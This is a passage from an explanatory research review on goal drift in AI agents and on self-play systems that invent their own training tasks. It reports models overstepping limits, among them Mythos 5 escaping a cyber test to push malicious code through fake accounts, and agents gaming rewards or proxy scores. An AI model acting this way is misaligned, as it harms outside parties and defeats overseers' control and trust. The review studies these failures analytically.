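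Reasoning at length helped in some cases. In another test, after a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the team changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Claude usually noticed the change. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks. But thinking did not help the same model when it inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio.

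The setting also mattered. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. It has to put the most urgent patients first from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m., and insured patients first after that. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, all but Qwen and the standard version of Gemini recovered completely. The team suggests that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The agent also sees the time every hour, so it doesn't have to work out that the temporary goal has expired. There were only five runs per condition, and a decent model might be reluctant to put insured patients first. A model that kept prioritizing the most urgent patients would score badly for drift, but it might be acting on its values rather than out of habit.

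### Forgetting the goal or failing to act on it

GPT-4o mini and Qwen both ended up with the wrong stocks but seem to have failed in different ways. Two steps after a 32-step emissions phase, GPT-4o mini was still planning to buy more low-emission stocks and did not mention profit. Qwen, by contrast, identified the correct goal but didn't carry it out.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) separates two kinds of drift along similar lines. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the information the agent is working from, as when a robot loses the goal of fetching a parcel. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but has lost the connection between the goal and the thing it is about, so the robot sets out to fetch the parcel and picks up the wrong box. Ordinary program code can address commitment drift by storing the goal outside the model and presenting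 it again at every step. Binding drift requires a reliable record of which object the goal refers to.

Arjmandi tried to demonstrate the distinction with an agent that plays puzzle games and keeps its plan in such an external store. The agent never abandoned its plan when the store was on, but abandoned it at essentially every step when the store was off, even though its aim at objects remained perfect. This is weak evidence, because with the store off, the program worked out the plan in the background and never showed it to the agent, so the agent could hardly have followed it. The result also rests on two or three runs of a single game. Arjmandi never produced binding drift, because the program prevented it by design, and the agent didn't complete a single level in 52 runs.

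The distinction is still useful for interpreting the trading experiments. Repeating the goal at every step would probably help GPT-4o mini, but it would do little for Qwen, which had already stated the goal correctly. Qwen had also not lost track of what the goal applied to, since it identified the stocks it should sell. It failed to act on its correct judgement, and neither of Arjmandi's categories covers that failure. This makes monitoring harder, because the agent's own account of its goal doesn't reveal the problem.

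### What the tests leave out

The researchers set all these subgoals in a prompt, which explained each one's purpose and specified exactly when it would end. An agent could pass by following the instructions, without working out that the subgoal was no longer useful, or fail by misreading them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it came up with its own subgoal and had to judge when to give it up.

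The models' weights also stayed the same throughout, so these experiments don't test the view that training turns means into ends. The experiments with keys and shields are more relevant to that view, even though their agents were much simpler. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only goals given in prompts, and they describe their work as a look at early indicators of intrinsification.

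The tested models are also out of date. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation for future frontier models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Menon's team finished its experiments in February 2026. No published study appears to have tested the far stronger models of late 2026 with a temporary goal that runs out. The improvement between the two studies suggests that those models would do better still when working from their own records, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would recover from someone else's mistakes.

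Recent work on longer tasks shows that drift remains a practical problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats goal drift as separate from the gradual loss of accuracy that comes with more steps. It describes results from Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. These breakdowns aren't clearly related to how full the context is. That fits the finding that length itself isn't the cause, but it also means that counting past examples won't predict when an agent goes wrong. Imitation might help explain why an agent stays in a loop once it has begun.

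Emptying the context doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent on a long job needs to know what it has already done. Many systems compress the record instead, but *The Horizon Gap* warns that compression can cause drift when it silently erases something the agent needed.

According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is also hard to catch because it builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible. The standard defences the paper lists include dividing a task into subgoals and checking the result before the agent declares itself finished. But agents don't reliably follow their plans, and a final check may find a problem only after most of the work is done. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to train a second agent that watches the first one as it works and steers it back.

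### Forbidden means to an unchanged goal

Several incidents in 2026 might look like better evidence of drift, since they involved some of the strongest models taking steps that nobody had assigned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude worked around access restrictions on real websites or submitted a form it should not have. The company judged the impact minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

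A more serious case occurred while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulation in July, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI had given the model internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

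The behaviour in these reports can be explained without a new goal. Mythos 5 had to find the flag, and the fake accounts were a way to get it. Handing the model the flag halfway through would have helped show whether it had also come to value breaking into software, in which case it would have carried on. If it wanted only the flag, it would have had no further use for the fake accounts, just as the office robot no longer needs to block its off switch once it has the parcel.

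Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". The second fault is close to the opposite of drift. The model held on to its assigned task so firmly that it ignored limits any reasonable person would have taken for granted, and it would have scored full marks on a test that rewarded sticking to the goal.

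The motivated reasoning matters for how we read an agent's own explanations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Qwen's unsold stocks were a much milder example of the same gap between what a model can correctly say and what it then does. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o about curing cancer tested only what the model could say.

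The problem persists in later models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resorted to unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors, in tests where every action was simulated. Researchers have run this sort of test on late-2026 models. It measures which means an agent will use, but not how long the agent keeps using them after they stop helping.

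### Testing a subgoal the agent chose itself

To settle whether agents let go of subgoals that have stopped being useful, researchers would have to let the agents set those subgoals themselves. They could give an agent a long task with a known score, such as running a simulated company for thousands of steps, and have it record its subgoals. One agent might decide to stockpile a scarce component, another to cultivate a particular supplier. After the agent had pursued a subgoal for some time, the researchers would change the environment so that the subgoal no longer helped its score. The component would become cheap and plentiful, or the supplier would close. Matching runs without the change would show how often agents drop subgoals anyway.

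The main measurement would compare the agent's score with that of the best available policy, starting when the agent first receives evidence of the change, so that it isn't blamed for something it couldn't know. The comparison is with the best policy because dropping a subgoal at once isn't always best. Suppose a stockpile costs 1 to keep for another month, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the component will become scarce again and the stockpile will be worth 30. Keeping it is worth 3 on average, so an agent that holds on is sensible. If the chance is one in a hundred, keeping it is worth only 0.3, and an agent that goes on paying for storage is not sensible. The researchers would also have to score what the agent fails to undo separately from its new actions, and adjust for how much it had accumulated, or they would repeat the problem with the unsold stocks.

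Each run would split into two copies at the moment of the change. One would keep its full record, and the other would get an empty context with the company in the same state. If only the first copy kept stockpiling, the subgoal would be in the record, and clearing the context would remove it. A third agent would first be trained, with its weights updated, over many runs in which stockpiling was always useful. It would then start with an empty context in a world where stockpiling was useless. If it stockpiled anyway, while an otherwise identical model without that training did not, the means would have become an end in the way the third view predicts. If it checked the component's price, recognized that stockpiling was pointless and spent the money elsewhere, the result would support the second view in a test that no prompt-based experiment has yet included.

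## Whether agents that generate their own training goals stay tied to an outside reward

The agents in the trading and hospital tests got their temporary goals from a prompt. Other agents invent the tasks they train on, as OaK would with its subtasks, so the goals they choose affect what they can do later, and perhaps what they pursue. Such an agent needs a score to tell good goals from bad ones. Whether it stays tied to its designers' reward depends on who computes that score, whether the agent can influence it, and whether it reflects the designers' task or only how much the agent can learn.

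### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes an early agent that could influence its own score. The program searched for new concepts in fields from set theory to chip design, and for new rules of thumb to guide the search. Every concept and rule had a number called its Worth. In a naval war game, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the Worth of an energy gun fell from 500 to 100 as the program gained experience, while the Worth of better weapons rose towards a maximum of 1,000. Simulated battles tied these numbers to something outside the program's own bookkeeping.

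One of the first rules that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth score close to the maximum. Lenat watched it closely and found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This sort of trick was hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he wrote. In the end he moved a small amount of code to where the rules could not change it.

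Lenat's program favoured rules with high scores, which was enough for H59 to do well by raising its own score without doing any work. His remedy, a scorer that the learner can't edit, is now common, but an agent can still score well under it without doing anything useful.

### Goals chosen for what they teach

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Cédric Colas and others have built robots and simulated agents that set their own goals. They call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". A typical agent picks a goal, such as moving its hand to a certain point, tries to reach it and records how well it did. It then practises the kinds of goal where its ability is changing fastest:

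learning progress = | recent success rate − earlier success rate |

Suppose the office robot's success at opening doors has risen from 40% to 60%, while it still always crosses an empty room and never balances a parcel on its head. It will practise opening doors, because its success at the other two goals hasn't changed. If it starts to forget how to cross the room, it will practise that too, because the formula uses the absolute value of the change.

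The formula contains no term for an outside reward such as delivered parcels. These researchers mostly want an agent with a wide range of skills that someone can use later. Such an agent has no outside reward to drift from, but it may not practise the skills its designers will need.

In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) split the agent into a teacher that proposes goals and a student that tries to reach them. The teacher earns reward when the student reaches a goal with some effort, and loses reward when the goal is too easy or the student fails. As the student improves, the goals get harder. The method solved tasks in randomly generated worlds where other kinds of intrinsic reward had failed.

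Success depends on the student reaching the goal in the environment, not on the teacher's judgment. But the basic teacher reward measures only the goal's difficulty. The student's reward provides the link to the designers' task, because it can add the environment's reward to the reward for reaching goals. The earlier limits on the size of an intrinsic reward therefore apply.

### Reward functions that a language model writes

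In *Eureka* (2023), the language model GPT-4 reads a simulator's code and a short description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a separate simulated robot with each one, then measures how well each robot does the task using a score that the designers fixed in advance. GPT-4 gets the best reward function back, along with statistics from the training run, and writes improved versions.

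The language model can write any reward, but a reward is kept only if a robot trained on it scores well. This is the optimal reward problem that Singh, Lewis and Barto described, with a language model doing the search. Its rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on every task in one set, and on 15 of 20 in a second set that used robot hands.

Most of the successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, yet the robots did the task better by the designers' own score. So an agent can drift from a hand-written reward without drifting from what its designers want. The danger is then that the fixed score may omit something the designers care about. If it counts only turns of the pen, the loop will keep a reward even if it wears out the robot's motors.

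### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model without any human-written problems. As the proposer, the model writes short Python programs and inputs for them. As the solver, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that gives a stated output, or reconstructs a program from examples. The process can start from one program that returns its input unchanged.

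The fixed part is a code executor, which runs the programs. It rejects a proposed program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different results on two runs. For the rest, it supplies the correct output and checks the solver's answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

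Zhao and his co-authors describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty the most. The formula in fact pays more the less often the solver succeeds, until it never succeeds. With eight attempts, a problem solved four times earns 0.5 and a problem solved once earns 0.875. The proposer can't aim exactly for one success, though, and it gets nothing if there are none. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

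(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the best p would be about 6%. The proposer therefore does best with problems that the solver usually gets wrong, whether or not anyone would want them solved.

The method raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had been trained on 57,000 curated examples. The model's mathematics score rose by 15 points, although the method trained it only on code. Larger models gained more.

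Much of the benefit came from training the model to solve problems rather than to propose them. In a test with a different 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, the average rose to 45.4.

They also reported an "uh-oh moment" in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while devising a problem, wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The team found several worrying passages like this and concluded that the method still needs human oversight. However, this passage is weak evidence of a new goal, because the prompt had asked for a puzzle that would be hard for a test subject, and training rewarded the model for stumping the solver. The model described that assignment in alarming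 words, and nobody tested whether it would try to outsmart people in any other setting.

### Problems that are solvable but useless

A proposer can also satisfy its instructions with trivial work. To make problems harder over time, Zhao and his co-authors asked the model to build new programs on top of its old ones. It often wrote a program that just returned the old program's result, so the new problem was no harder.

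Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw a more serious version in much longer runs. Their aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove them. A second copy, the Conjecturer, looked at each unsolved theorem and wrote an easier, related one for practice. A third copy, the Guide, never changed during the run and rated how relevant and how clearly stated each practice theorem was. The Conjecturer's reward was

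solve-rate reward × Guide's rating

where the first part resembles the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero.

When the team removed the Guide's rating, the Conjecturer gradually turned to long, convoluted statements. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length, and more than 80% of the statements ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The solver got more usable practice problems but proved fewer of the targets. The team projected that it would eventually prove 65.5% of them, against 67.1% with the Guide. That gap is small, given that the projections can be off by about a point.

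A second comparison gave a clearer result. When the Conjecturer also stopped seeing the unsolved theorems, it still produced many difficult problems, but the solver did no better on the target theorems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning and no invented problems. Although Lean had checked every practice proof correctly, the practice problems were no longer related to the theorems the designers wanted proved.

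Designers could avoid this by not training the proposer, which reduced performance only slightly in Absolute Zero. But when Bailey and colleagues tried it, the solver soon mastered the problems the untrained Conjecturer tended to write and ran short of new ones. It ended up performing worse than both versions with a trained Conjecturer that saw the targets. So in long runs, the proposer has to keep changing, and something has to keep its problems relevant.

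*CompassPlay* (2026) measures relevance more directly, because two problems that the solver gets right equally often may exercise quite different skills. For each invented problem, it calculates how training on that problem would change the solver's weights and compares this with the change that would help on a reference set. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point the same way. For coding, the reference set is a fixed group of outside problems with known solutions, which the proposer never sees in its prompts. This reward tracks the designers' task more closely than a solve rate does, if the reference set represents that task well.

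### What happens without a filter on the problems

A checker can do two jobs: deciding which problems are fit for training and marking the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested these separately with a model of 4 billion parameters that wrote programs and predicted their outputs. Their filter let in only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They rewarded the model's answers either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same problem. Under the agreement reward, if 9 of 16 answers match, each of those nine earns 9/16. If all 16 answers are wrong but identical, each earns 1.

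With the filter on, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when neither the proposer's nor the solver's reward used the true output. With the filter off, accuracy fell below 1% in all four combinations of rewards. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. Solvers rewarded for matching the true output also failed, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the display, which left no stable correct answers to learn.

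The team repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language where every accepted program has exactly one output. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers didn't collapse, but they hardly improved. So the filter matters most where the environment allows ambiguous problems, as most real environments do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default when either the filter or the reward's link to reality fails, but in these experiments a good filter alone was enough to prevent it.

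A partial failure of the filter was hard to notice. When it let through 20% of the faulty programs, accuracy on the trained task stayed at 65%. When it let through 40%, that accuracy dropped to 0.4%, but the average score on a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level. Designers who watched only that average would have thought training was going acceptably.

Some methods already depend on agreement among answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Agent0, which extends self-play to tasks that use software tools and trains its solver on the majority answer. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) covers longer tasks and is stricter: it discards any invented task whose completion a program can't verify, and rewards the solver for each verified subtask.

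Many useful tasks have no such test. For open-ended questions about documents, *SCOPE* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to write marking criteria, grade the answers and screen the questions. Without the screening, the question-writing model began to produce generic questions unrelated to the document, because these earned more reward. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) adds that without a reliable measure of success, a model that proposes tasks can't measure how hard they are, so they may swing between trivial and impossible. It may also keep producing neat, familiar tasks and too few of the rare but demanding ones.

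### Safety behaviour that nobody was rewarding

A model can get better at solving the problems it invents while losing other qualities its designers wanted. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that all the Absolute Zero models they tested scored worse on tests of safe behaviour after self-training than the models they had started from. When the team repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

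Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found a larger effect in models that developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Over 500 steps of Absolute Zero or a similar method, three small models' refusal rates fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%. The code executor does not check whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the reward did nothing to preserve refusals as the weights changed.

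The results don't show that inventing goals caused the loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and their comparisons don't include an equal amount of training on problems that people wrote. A lower refusal rate also doesn't mean that the model has acquired a harmful goal, since it may just have forgotten part of its earlier training.

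Liu and his co-authors propose a remedy that resembles the KL penalty but applies to only a small part of the network. They identified the internal features most responsible for refusals, fewer than 2% of the total, and penalised changes to those features. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as before. Adding a reward for safe answers instead preserved refusals less well and slowed the improvement. However, the models trained with the penalty turned down more harmless requests, in some settings nearly 18% of them. The paper gives two different values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the exact trade-off hard to judge.

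*SEABench* (2026) tested agents that improve themselves in several ways. They failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the same agents without self-improvement. The scenarios were designed to put the agents under pressure, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such failures would happen in normal use.

### Who keeps the score

| System | Who scores the goals | How the agent can influence the score | What the score measures |
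|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | The program's own records | By editing them, until Lenat protected some code | Credit for useful discoveries |
| AMIGo | A fixed formula | Through the student's performance | Difficulty |
| Eureka | The designers' task score | Through the robot's performance | The task, as the designers scored it |
| Absolute Zero | The code executor and the solver's success rate | Through the solver, which is the same model | Learnability |
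| Self-play with a Guide | Lean, the solve rate and a frozen judge | By writing problems that the judge overrates | Learnability and relevance to the targets |
| SCOPE | A frozen judge | By exploiting the judge's mistakes | Difficulty, by the judge's marks |
| CompassPlay | A comparison with reference problems | Through the problems it proposes | Likely benefit on those problems |

In Absolute Zero, the same model proposes problems and solves them, so its own answers determine how hard the problems seem. Suppose it could solve a problem in all eight attempts but deliberately fails one. Its reward as proposer rises from 0 to 0.125, but its average reward as solver falls from 1 to 0.81, because a wrong answer scores −0.5. If the two rewards count equally, cheating this way lowers the model's total reward. It would raise the total if the proposer's reward counted for more than one and a half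 times as much as the solver's, so the safeguard depends on a weight that designers have to set.

### Whether a fixed checker is enough

Safety researchers have a broader concern about open-ended learners, which never stop generating new goals. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in 2020 that control and creativity conflict in such systems, because the surprises that make open-ended search useful also make it hard to predict. Edward Hughes and others proposed in 2024 that a system is open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both new and learnable. A system could meet that definition forever without producing anything its designers want.

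A natural reply is that an agent cannot fool the checkers available in mathematics and code. Zhao and his co-authors argue similarly that feedback from a real environment helps to avoid the exploitation seen with learned reward models. They are right as far as correctness goes, since a proof that Lean accepts is valid however the agent found it.

The reply covers less than it seems to, because a checker can confirm that an answer is right but not that the problem was worth solving. Bailey's team handled this by steering practice towards a list of theorems they wanted proved. They expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest theorems, and suggest training it on which practice problems turn out to help. The Guide would then be learning what counts as relevant, but its judgments could still be checked against the list of unproved theorems. Designers of a general office assistant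 have no such list, so they couldn't check relevance this way.

Very few of these studies measure drift from an intended reward directly. Most report test scores and some report refusals, but either can fall for other reasons. The number of target theorems proved is the closest to a direct measure, but a solver may prove fewer because its practice didn't help, even if its goal hasn't changed. None of the self-play experiments gave the finished model a choice between its designers' task and the kind of puzzle it set itself during training.

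In another part of their work, Shao and colleagues did separate an intended result from a proxy. They gave agents records of past cases that noted which actions had earned high ratings. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent that built up such records came to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked for. In 40 cases with hand-written records, leading models of 2025 nevertheless chose the action with the best record more than 60% of the time, over the one that served the user or the business. This directly measures the gap between the proxy and the intended result, but the agents did not invent their own goals or change their weights.
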